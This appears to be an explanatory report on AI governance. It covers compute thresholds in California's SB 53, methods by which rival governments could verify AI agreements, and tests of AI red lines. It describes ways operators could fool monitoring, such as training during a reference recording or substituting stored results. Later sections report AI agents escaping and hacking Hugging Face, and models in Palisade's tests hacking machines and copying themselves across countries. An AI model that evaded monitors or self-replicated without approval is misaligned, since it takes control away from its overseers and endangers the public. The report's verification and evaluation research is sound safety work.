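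Older estimates were much lower. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition system from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year. At that pace, the compute needed for the 10²⁶ capability would take more than four years to fall below 10²⁵. Both rates are averages, and the compute needed for dangerous skills might fall faster or more slowly than for others. At either rate, a threshold that a legislature expects to last a decade would be badly out of date.

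Anthropic provided more direct evidence in December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, confirmed that the figure included reinforcement learning. Some of the world's most capable models therefore fell below the threshold that California and New York had set to identify such models.

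The law may still cover their developer. Under SB 53, a company that has trained one model above the threshold is a "frontier developer", but its smaller models don't count as "frontier models", so duties tied to a particular frontier model don't apply to them. Anthropic's largest models may also be above the threshold, since Kaplan wrote "most" rather than "all". A commenter on the forum LessWrong thought the statement was consistent with higher figures for the company's Mythos and Fable models (discussion at backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

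One gap in SB 53, California's AI safety law, became public in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on a training compute figure of 10²⁶ FLOPs, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

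### Whether to lower the line or replace it

The simplest response is to lower the threshold. McCandlish said that Anthropic had been recommending 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026, and that this would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because it believes it trains more efficiently. The company put the number into a draft federal bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices.

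David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objected that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use about 100 times more compute than the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. That may be true of the very largest models, but the gap is less than tenfold for most Claude models released in 2026, so his figure overstates how far the threshold is from the frontier.

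Sacks has a stronger point about the future. To keep covering the same capability, a legislature would have to lower the threshold every year. At a sixfold annual gain, 10²⁶ would fall to less than 5×10²³ after three years, and a training run that once cost $140 million would cost about $650,000, even if chips got no cheaper. Thousands of organisations could afford that. A regulator could instead keep the threshold near the frontier and cover only a few companies, but the threshold would then miss models with capabilities that had seemed dangerous a few years earlier.

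California's legislators made the threshold harder to adjust quickly. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology only sends recommendations to the legislature, which must pass another bill to change the threshold. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

Lawmakers could also return to the Oxford idea of setting thresholds by capability. The Venice statement develops this further, proposing "early-warning thresholds" at which a model is close to crossing a red line. Developers would need to do only limited testing on models below these thresholds, but would have to make a detailed case that models above them are safe. Capability thresholds address what people fear, and they don't go out of date as training gets cheaper. The drawbacks are that testing comes late,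 since a model has to be at least partly trained first, and that the developer would usually run the tests.

The two kinds of threshold can work together. A low compute threshold could require developers to notify the government and run some inexpensive tests, and the results could then determine whether stricter duties apply. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found that its 166 experts generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with a specific purpose.

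Other proposals regulate the company instead of the model. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that has no compute threshold and covers any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. A company can't avoid the rule by training more efficiently unless it also spends less. But a small group that copied an expensive technique cheaply would not be covered.

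In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean propose more thorough reporting, in which AI companies would regularly disclose how they use all their compute and an independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for research on making AI more capable and 19 percent for serving customers, with the rest split among safeguards, other research and idle capacity.

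Spending figures show why a company's total compute might be more informative than its largest training run. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, 2026). At the rough prices above, a run of 10²⁶ operations would account for less than 2 percent of that. Much of the rest may go on experiments and on running models that help to develop their successors, none of which a register of training runs would cover. Full disclosure, however, would require companies to reveal commercially sensitive information, and someone would have to decide, for example, whether making a model more reliable is safety work or capability research.

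### Why a national register does not let countries check each other

If the United States and China both adopted the Beijing clause and kept complete domestic registers, each government would know about its own companies' training runs but would have no right to see the other's register. The international audit in the same statement would examine whether a country's regulations met global standards, rather than whether its laboratories had declared every run.

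The one international provision in Biden's order directed the Commerce Department to propose requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who rented their chips to train large models. Washington could have learned about some Chinese projects from these reports, but only those using American services, and the order gave China nothing in return.

Sharing the registers would be a start. The two governments would first need to agree on what to count, such as whether reinforcement learning is part of a training run. They would also have to decide how to treat their own projects. Laws like SB 53 deal with developers that might want to avoid regulation, but in an agreement between rivals, the government itself might want to hide something. The EU's AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, and an American or Chinese register would probably do the same, even though military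 projects are among those a rival would most want to know about.

Some proposals would go further than domestic reporting. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty with a compute threshold above which developers would face audits of their models, security and management under international supervision. The auditors would not work for the government they were checking, but they would begin with the developers and models they knew about, much as CORRTEX could measure only the nuclear tests that a country had announced.

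Undeclared runs become more worrying as training takes less compute. In the same LessWrong discussion, backslashN pointed out that one plan for an international agreement would let researchers publish improvements in training methods, on the assumption that inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If a frontier model needs less than 10²⁶ operations, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner, and there are many more of them to find. The commenter who had discussed the Mythos and Fable models replied that the most dangerous capabilities might still need more compute than that. He guessed that new methods could cut the compute needed to match Fable 5 to a third, which would still be about 10²⁶ operations, but neither commenter had access to the training records.

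A government would need evidence from chips and data centres to find undeclared training runs, or to confirm that a declared run used the amount of compute its developer reported.

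## Checking how AI chips and data centres are used

At Venice in September 2024, the IDAIS scientists proposed a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, financed by many governments and philanthropists, to develop methods of gathering such evidence. The first methods would let a state check a developer's test results and confirm that promised safeguards were in place, before states tried to check each other's training runs. The scientists listed independent audits, software records and mechanisms on AI chips as possible means, and asked international teams to build them and try to break them.

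Copies of the statement differ on the size of the funds. The version in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* gives a target of a third of AI research and development, while another asks for "a significant fraction". Actual spending has been tiny by comparison. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), mentions $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and an expected $2–10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms in general.

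The statement does not explain how any of the methods would work. Engineers and policy researchers have since worked out much of the detail. The strengths and gaps of their work are easiest to see when it is used to check a single claim, such as that a particular data centre did no unregistered large training run in the past year.

Suppose the centre has 25,000 H100 chips, each performing 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they can perform about 3.2×10²⁶ operations in a year. If an agreement requires registration of any run above 10²⁵ operations, an operator hiding a run of about that size would have to conceal only about 3 percent of what the centre can do in a year.

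### Finding and counting the chips

Inspectors can start by visiting a data centre, counting its chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) think states could do this immediately, because it needs permission to enter but no new technology. The count sets an upper limit on how much computing the operator could hide there. The inspection would also reveal the centre's location and size to a rival, which would be useful in a war. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless told each other where their nuclear bases were.

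A chip could also report its own location. Servers at known places would send it messages and time the replies. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply would prove that the chip is nearby. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make a different device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart think today's chips probably need better protection against this. Chinese authorities are also already suspicious of tracking functions in American chips.

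Counting the chips in one building doesn't rule out the operator having others elsewhere. On the same assumptions, about 800 chips in another building could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in a year. Baker and colleagues quote an estimate that Nvidia would ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024, so 800 would be about one in every 2,000 of them.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because developers are learning to spread one training run over many small sites. Few companies make advanced chips, which makes the chips easier to track. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples of chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction. Chips already sold are harder to track, because someone would have to find out where they all went.

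### Declaring the work without giving it away

Next, the operator declares what the chips did. In the RAND design, the declaration includes each model's weights (its learned parameters), code, training data and intermediate results. This commits the operator to a detailed account that inspectors can test, though the declaration proves nothing by itself. It also contains nearly everything a competitor would want to steal.

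The usual solution is a "trusted cluster", in effect a room-sized information barrier. The inspecting country supplies and runs the computers inside, so the host can't rig the results. The host controls the outer room, where it can block radio signals, search people for storage devices as they leave, and limit what comes out to a few characters, ideally just "pass" or "fail". *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a larger version, a data centre that both countries have verified, possibly on neutral ground. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

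Choosing chips for the cluster is also difficult. The inspectors would get the closest comparison by using the same type as the host, but Chinese inspectors might suspect that an American chip contains a back door that falsifies the test. They could instead simulate the chip in software, but an expert whom Baker's team interviewed estimated that this would cost roughly 10,000 times as much as running the real chip. A more practical option is for the host to rewrite its code for chips that the inspectors trust, though this would take extra work for every new kind of model.

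### Records signed by the chip

The chips could keep some of the records themselves. Many already have secure boot, which checks that a chip's basic software has an approved signature before running it. Approved software could regularly compute a short digital fingerprint of the model, code and data in use, and sign it with the chip's secret key. Inspectors would compare these fingerprints with the declaration. A fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the data behind it, but it no longer matches if the operator changes the data.

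An operator might switch the recording off during a secret run. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues outline a design in which secure boot is permanent, so the chip won't run without making its records. If that worked, the records would be the most precise evidence available, because every other method relies on inferring from outside what the chips are doing.

Some of the technology for these checks already exists. Nvidia, Huawei, Google and Graphcore have built or announced versions of confidential computing, which keeps data locked inside the hardware so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted some of these with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, to run safety tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers such tools usable today on a limited scale, for computations that aren't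 very sensitive.

Chipmakers designed these features mainly to protect a customer's data from thieves. Under a treaty, the features would have to withstand the government of the country where the chips are, which could take the chips apart in a laboratory. A graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020, and in 2024 alone Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own comparable technologies and those of its rival AMD. Manufacturers often can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip is made. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

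### Watching the network

Chips that are training a model together have to exchange updates constantly. For a model with 400 billion parameters, a full set of updates is 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while a 1,000-token answer to a customer takes up a few kilobytes. Inspectors could attach devices called network taps to the cables, record a random sample of the traffic, and check whether it fits the declared work.

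Scher and Thiergart prefer a cruder method that requires no access to the code. Engineers would divide the centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Text could still leave a group, but training updates would take too long to send. One group alone would need about six years for a training run of 10²⁵ operations. The example centre would have almost 200 groups, but the slow connections would make it hard to combine them. The protection would weaken as developers found ways to train with less compute or less frequent exchanges, and they are already doing both.

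Network taps expose much more of the operator's data than bandwidth limits do. The operator has to leave the traffic unencrypted or hand over the keys, which makes the data easier to steal. The most thorough taps would monitor the connections between individual chips, but manufacturers would have to redesign the proprietary hardware that contains those connections.

A related proposal, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), places a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor can take snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. Its casing might destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Two years later, monitoring devices are still at the pilot stage.

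### Re-running random pieces of the work

Inspectors can test the declared work by repeating only part of it. Developers regularly save the state of a model during training. The inspectors can load one saved state into the trusted cluster, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the next saved state. If the operator declared that a model was answering questions, the inspectors can put some of the same questions to that model and compare the answers. This would catch an operator who answered a million questions with a small model, claimed to have used a large one, and used the spare time on the chips for secret training.

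Suppose that 1 percent of the declared segments are false. A segment chosen at random is honest with probability 0.99, so the chance that 300 independent choices are all honest is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The inspectors therefore find at least one false segment with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

As a rule, inspectors need to re-run about 3 ÷ *f* segments for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false one, where *f* is the share of segments that are false. The total number of segments hardly matters, which limits the computing needed. If the centre's year consists of 100,000 equal segments, re-running 300 of them would take the equivalent of 75 chips working all year, compared with the centre's 25,000. An operator who used false declarations to hide a run of 10²⁵ operations would have to falsify about 3 percent of the work, so about 100 re-runs would be enough. If only 0.1 percent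 were false, the inspectors would need about 3,000.

The calculation assumes that the operator fixes its records before the inspectors choose which segments to check, perhaps by handing over a fingerprint of every segment. Otherwise a cheating operator could wait for the choice and then prepare the right answers. The calculation also assumes that the segments involve equal amounts of computing. If they didn't, the operator could hide a large run in a few enormous segments.

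The 95 percent chance of catching at least one false segment also depends on every false segment failing the test. If half of them pass, the chance falls to 78 percent. Some operators may get false segments past the test by writing code that loads a stored result instead of computing it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring training code to have a standard structure, which leaves fewer places to hide stored results, but they list detecting such tricks as an open problem.

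The check also has to pass honest segments. AI chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so rounding can make two runs of the same program differ slightly. If this caused 1 percent of honest segments to fail, inspectors who re-ran 300 segments from an honest operator would find at least one failure 95 percent of the time, as often as for the cheat in the example. Inspectors therefore have to accept near matches, but not matches so loose that false segments pass.

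Re-running can also test only the work that the operator declares. An operator might falsely say that some of the chips were idle, or overstate how long genuine work took, and the inspectors would still find every declared segment correct.

### Comparing electricity use with the declared work

To close this gap, inspectors need to account for all the centre's time. In the simplest of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe, electricity meters show how many hours the chips were active, and the inspectors calculate how many the declared work should have taken:

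chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose each H100 has a peak of 3.6×10¹⁸ operations an hour and the inspectors believe a skilled operator reaches 40 percent of it. The centre has 219 million chip-hours in a year. If the operator declares 3×10²⁶ operations, this accounts for 208 million chip-hours and leaves 11 million, enough for a hidden run of about 1.5×10²⁵ operations.

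If the operator's engineers have secretly reached 50 percent utilisation, the declared work took only 167 million chip-hours. The other 52 million would be enough for a run of 9×10²⁵ operations, nine times the threshold, but the inspectors would still believe that only 11 million were unaccounted for. Actual utilisation varies from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work and the hardware, so this method is better at finding large violations than small ones.

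The pattern of electricity use over time carries more information than the total. In November 2026, Kimpson tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He put a Rogowski coil, a loop that measures current without touching the wire, around the supply to a graphics processor (GPU), the usual kind of AI chip. He recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (using a finished model to answer questions). He trained a program on only the idling and inference so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways.

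When Kimpson mixed bursts of training into declared inference, the program detected all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. These results are much better than earlier researchers expected. Scher and Thiergart had thought it would be difficult to tell from power use what a chip was doing if a government was trying to disguise it.

But Kimpson devised the disguises himself, and a government would have more time and money to find better ones. He also found a serious weakness. The program learns from a recording of honest work, and if the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the program can treat training as normal and raise no alarm. False alarms could also be a problem. If the single false alarm represented a steady rate, 25,000 chips would set off nearly 3,000 an hour. Inspectors could choose to respond only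 when many chips raised the alarm together, since a large training run needs many chips at once.

The method also treats all training as forbidden. A registered training run would produce the same kind of signal as an unregistered one, so inspectors would have to go back to counting chip-hours and re-running work. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes growing interest in agreements that would confine the monitored chips to inference, because they are easier to check, but warns against relying on them entirely. Such agreements suit a pause on all training, whereas a limit on the size of training runs would let some training continue but be harder to check.

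### Asking the people who work there

Hundreds of people help build a leading model, and any of them might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. In the programme they propose, employees could confidentially read some of what their employer had declared and would regularly meet inspectors in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. The programme could also offer them anonymity and rewards. Agreed limits on what inspectors could ask would protect trade secrets, although employees would always know more than the questions covered.

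Governments could set up a whistleblower programme without inventing anything. Whistleblowers could reveal a second data centre as well as a false record in the first. They could also expose cheating that defeats technical methods, such as training during Kimpson's reference recording.

Nobody knows how likely a whistleblower is to come forward. A government could give a secret run to a small, loyal team and watch its members closely. It would also need fewer people now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training AI systems to report violations, but the people in charge of the run could remove that training.

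### What is ready now

The RAND paper groups these methods into six layers, each of which could check compliance on its own if fully developed. Three are technical: features on the chip, network taps, and sensors combined with re-running. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

Several weak layers could together form a strong system. If each of the six had a 40 percent chance of detecting a violation and their failures were independent, at least one would detect it about 95 percent of the time. But a government that broke an agreement would probably try to defeat all six at once, so their failures would be related and the real figure would be lower.

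The three reports differ on how soon the methods would be ready.

| Report | What could start soon | What needs development | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, MIRI | Physical inspections, whistleblower programmes and interviews | The "vast majority" of methods, including trusted data centres | Years for most, but under two for one version of FlexHEG |
| Baker and colleagues, RAND | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence | Chip features, taps and sensors, which a state could probably evade for now | No overall estimate |
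| Harack and colleagues, Oxford | Agreements to pool resources, and some sharing of knowledge and chips | Checks on what data centres compute | Not possible today, but possible after five years of serious effort |

Scher and Thiergart sound more optimistic than the table suggests. They think states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, because greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume that countries will want to keep even military uses of AI secret while submitting them to checks, and that developers will be able to train large models across scattered sites. Under those assumptions, rules about data-centre computing cannot be verified today. The reports therefore disagree more about how much governments would let inspectors see than about engineering.

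The three reports' agreement on the state of the technology is also weaker evidence than it would be if they didn't share authors. Scher co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Oxford and RAND reports.

A government that wanted an agreement now would have to use blunter methods. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed shut. With better verification tools, the centres could be used again during the pause. He describes himself as a non-expert, but his conclusion fits the RAND and Oxford assessments. It also suggests that the tools matter politically, because few governments would agree to a pause that switched off the AI services their economies use.

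### The pilots of 2026 and the July request

Engineers have begun to build some of these systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is combining network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. This matters because both companies have a commercial interest in verification.

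Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve, which could make some re-running unnecessary. It uses a zkSNARK, a short mathematical proof that a computer did a calculation correctly. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the calculation or seeing the secret data in it. A company first commits to a particular model and can then prove that each answer came from that model. Inspectors could use these proofs to confirm that a centre's customers were using the declared model. They would still need another method to find out what the rest of the chips were doing.

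Chinese experts have shown interest in the same techniques. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua CISS argues for tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Dong says cryptography can "already" prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That is true in principle, but no one had come close to doing it with large models until recently, and FlashProve is still a prototype.

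The field has also grown. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss confidential computing, re-running, sensors and mathematical proofs. FAR.AI, which helped found IDAIS, organised the workshop with the Center for AI Safety.

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support the development of tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI development, which would control how fast companies use AI to build better AI. The request did not commit them to slowing down. But a company that slows down alone expects its competitors to overtake it, so its leaders have good reason to want a way to check every company.

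Policy groups took up the theme within weeks. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post on Noahpinion by researchers from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, included faster development of verification technology among seven areas for action. In its full report, IFP also asks Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. In September the Center for American Progress, another think tank, argued that people trying to keep AI under control most needed time, and that the United States and China could start to create some at their meeting that month.

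### What governments have done, and where the ideas came from

The September talks led to a more limited proposal, a channel for AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Washington could use it to warn Beijing that an American model had escaped, but the channel would not show whether an American company had trained a model in secret.

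Other official bodies have recommended or funded research on verification. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, recommends studying software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that confirms what developers have done, and protection for whistleblowers. It also warns that reports by developers can't replace checks by outsiders. The brief is scientific advice and doesn't commit any member state. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has paid for research, including the University of Birmingham's *Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification* project, which was due to run from April 2025 to September 2026. No government is known to have agreed to let a rival use any of these methods in its data centres.

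The UN brief and the Venice statement both mention audit trails in software and mechanisms in hardware. One may have influenced the other, but both drew on older research. In April 2020, a large group of researchers from companies, universities and think tanks published a paper on how AI developers could make claims that others could check. The paper sorted the methods into institutional, software and hardware mechanisms. Yoshua Bengio, who later co-founded IDAIS, was one of its many authors. By the time of the Venice meeting, researchers had also published methods for re-running parts of a training run.

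The Venice scientists didn't invent the methods, and their request was too general to direct anyone's research. Officials could not use it to judge whether a country had contributed enough money or to decide which claim the first instruments should test. The technical reports are much more specific, but they would probably have appeared without the Venice statement. Scher and Thiergart published their 140-page report only two months after Venice, too soon for the statement to have prompted it.

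People around IDAIS have contributed to the research more directly. Robert Trager signed the Venice statement and then helped to lead the Oxford report, which a member of the Safe AI Forum's staff co-wrote. The Forum's Saad Siddiqui and its co-founder Conor McGurk also worked on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), a study of which kinds of safety research rival countries could share without giving away dangerous capabilities or secrets. It concluded that verification might be one of them.

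### The joint paper of November 2026

The Forum followed that conclusion with *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors published on 24 November 2026. It comes closer than any IDAIS statement to a detailed proposal signed by people from both countries. Its twelve authors include Lu Chuanying, who took part in the Brookings–Tsinghua war games, and Wang Dong, a Chinese scholar of international relations.

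They begin with lessons from earlier cooperation and then consider how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. This is the step that the Venice statement left out. "Training must be safe" gives an inspector nothing to measure, whereas "this data centre did no unregistered run above 10²⁵ operations" tells her what to count. The authors then discuss three approaches that they regard as complementary:

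- **Oversight-based verification** relies on people and institutions. Audits, inspections and whistleblower programmes fit here.
- **Proof-based verification** relies on evidence about the computation itself. Re-running segments and cryptographic proofs such as FlashProve's are natural examples.
- **Infrastructure-based verification** relies on the physical equipment, such as chips, network cables and power supplies.

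Sorting the methods this way could help negotiators, because each approach requires a government to accept something different. Under oversight, it must admit foreigners or let its citizens talk to them. Proofs require it to trust mathematics and software that both sides have examined. To have its infrastructure monitored, it must allow devices into some of its most valuable buildings. A government that rejected foreign inspectors might still accept proofs, and the two sides could start with those.

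Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could develop the tools together, so that each would trust the result. Joint development would ease fears of back doors better than having either country offer its own equipment. It would also teach each side how the other might defeat the system, a risk that the Soviet and American scientists on the *Slava* had accepted on a smaller scale.

The paper says that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. It is intended as preparation for more capable AI systems, which may call for more ambitious measures, and is not offered as a draft treaty. It appeared less than two weeks before 5 December 2026, so the lack of an official response by then is little indication of whether either government will use it.

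## Checking red lines defined by what an AI system does

Evidence from chips and data centres can show how much computing went into a model, but not whether the model will deceive its makers or help someone build a weapon. The red lines that the IDAIS scientists drew in Beijing in March 2024 concern this kind of behaviour, so checking them means testing the model itself. This is difficult even for the ban on AI systems copying themselves, which looks like the easiest line to test. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether models have crossed it, mainly because they define copying differently.

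### What would cross each line

The Beijing statement from IDAIS gives each of its five lines one or two sentences.

| Red line | What the statement rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | AI able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", including by creating a new system at least as capable | Whether an instruction to make a copy counts as approval |
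| Power seeking | Actions that "unduly" increase an AI system's power and influence | Which increases are undue |
| Weapons | AI that substantially increases people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or that violates the treaties on biological and chemical weapons | How much help is substantial |
| Cyberattacks | AI able to carry out attacks by itself that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | How large a loss is serious |
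| Deception | AI able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it can or will cross the other lines | How often is "consistently" |

A model crosses the lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception as soon as it is able to do these things, even if it never does them. It crosses the line on power seeking only if it acts to gain power. To check the line on weapons, testers would have to compare what people can do with and without the model's help.

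The scientists wanted tests for these red lines before there was any serious risk of a model crossing one. They put the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The Venice statement from IDAIS added that developers should convince the authorities in their own country.

In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification, according to FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. They also warned that some systems already had the "capability and propensity" to undermine human control, distinguishing two things that the Beijing lines had combined. Testers check whether a model is capable of copying itself by telling it to do so and seeing whether it succeeds. They measure its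 propensity to copy itself by giving it some other task, leaving it an opportunity to make a copy, and watching what it does.

### Fudan's test and Britain's test

If American and Chinese officials wanted a replication test that both would accept, they would have to agree on what counts as a copy, where the test takes place, how much help the model gets, how many successes count as crossing the line, and who runs the test. Researchers have made these choices in very different ways.

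In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI models had already crossed the red line on self-replication (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). The team connected each model to software for operating a computer, started it in a folder containing its own code and weights, and told it to make a running copy on the same machine. The model then worked without human help. A copy counted if it worked like the original, ran separately from it and kept running afterwards. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in five, and neither model refused the task in any trial.

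Ten trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Five successes are consistent with a true rate of about 24 to 76 percent, but even 24 percent would mean that the model could do the task.

The team then tested more models. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate, including one whose model was small enough to run on a personal computer. They counted systems with success rates as low as one success in ten trials. Their definition now explicitly required the copy to be on a device the system "has access to".

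Britain's AI Security Institute has a broader set of tests, RepliBench, covering what an AI system would need to do to spread across the internet by itself, including getting hold of its weights, obtaining computers, installing itself on them and staying there. Tasks include passing the identity checks required for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud company. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models in summer 2025 succeeded over 60 percent. Even so, the institute considered models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions".

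High scores on separate tasks are compatible with a low chance of completing them all in sequence. If an AI system had to get through four stages, with an independent 60 percent chance at each, it would finish

0.6⁴ ≈ 13%

of the time.

The number of attempts matters too. According to Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks when the testers gave it ten attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is *p*, the chance of at least one success in ten is

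1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

A model with about a 6.7 percent chance of success on each attempt has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. It could therefore cross a red line that allowed no successes in ten attempts and stay well short of one that is crossed only when most attempts succeed.

The Fudan researchers and the British institute could both be right, because they tested different things. The systems in the Fudan tests had to copy some files and start a program on a computer they already controlled. The British tests covered most of what a runaway AI system would need. The institute also defines self-replication as copying that nobody has explicitly asked for, whereas the Fudan team asked its systems to copy themselves.

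On a plain reading, the Beijing statement favours Fudan, because it says that no AI system should be "able" to copy itself and doesn't mention stealing weights or buying computing power. A developer's lawyer could answer that the researchers gave both approval, by telling the system to replicate, and assistance, by supplying the computer. The British tests come closer to the danger the scientists presumably had in mind, since a copy on a laboratory machine is easy to switch off. *SOCK* (2025), another set of tests, sorts models into levels of replication and persistence. If negotiators did the same, they could attach different consequences to a copy that stays on the same machine and a copy that spreads.

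### The results of 2026

Air and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research narrowed the gap between the two tests in May 2026. Their agents had to break into another computer, copy a model onto it and start the copy. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6 percent of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent.

In one demonstration, the researchers gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, a model anyone can download, on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next spread to India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

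The target computers were easy to break into because each had a single simple flaw and no real defences. The researchers also told the agents which computer to attack. An agent on the open internet would have to find poorly protected machines with suitable chips, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle. But Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since these tests, so the rates in the table below are probably out of date.

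Whether a model crosses the line also depends on how testers treat refusals. Air and colleagues excluded refusals because they were measuring capability.

| Model | Working copies, excluding refusals | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |

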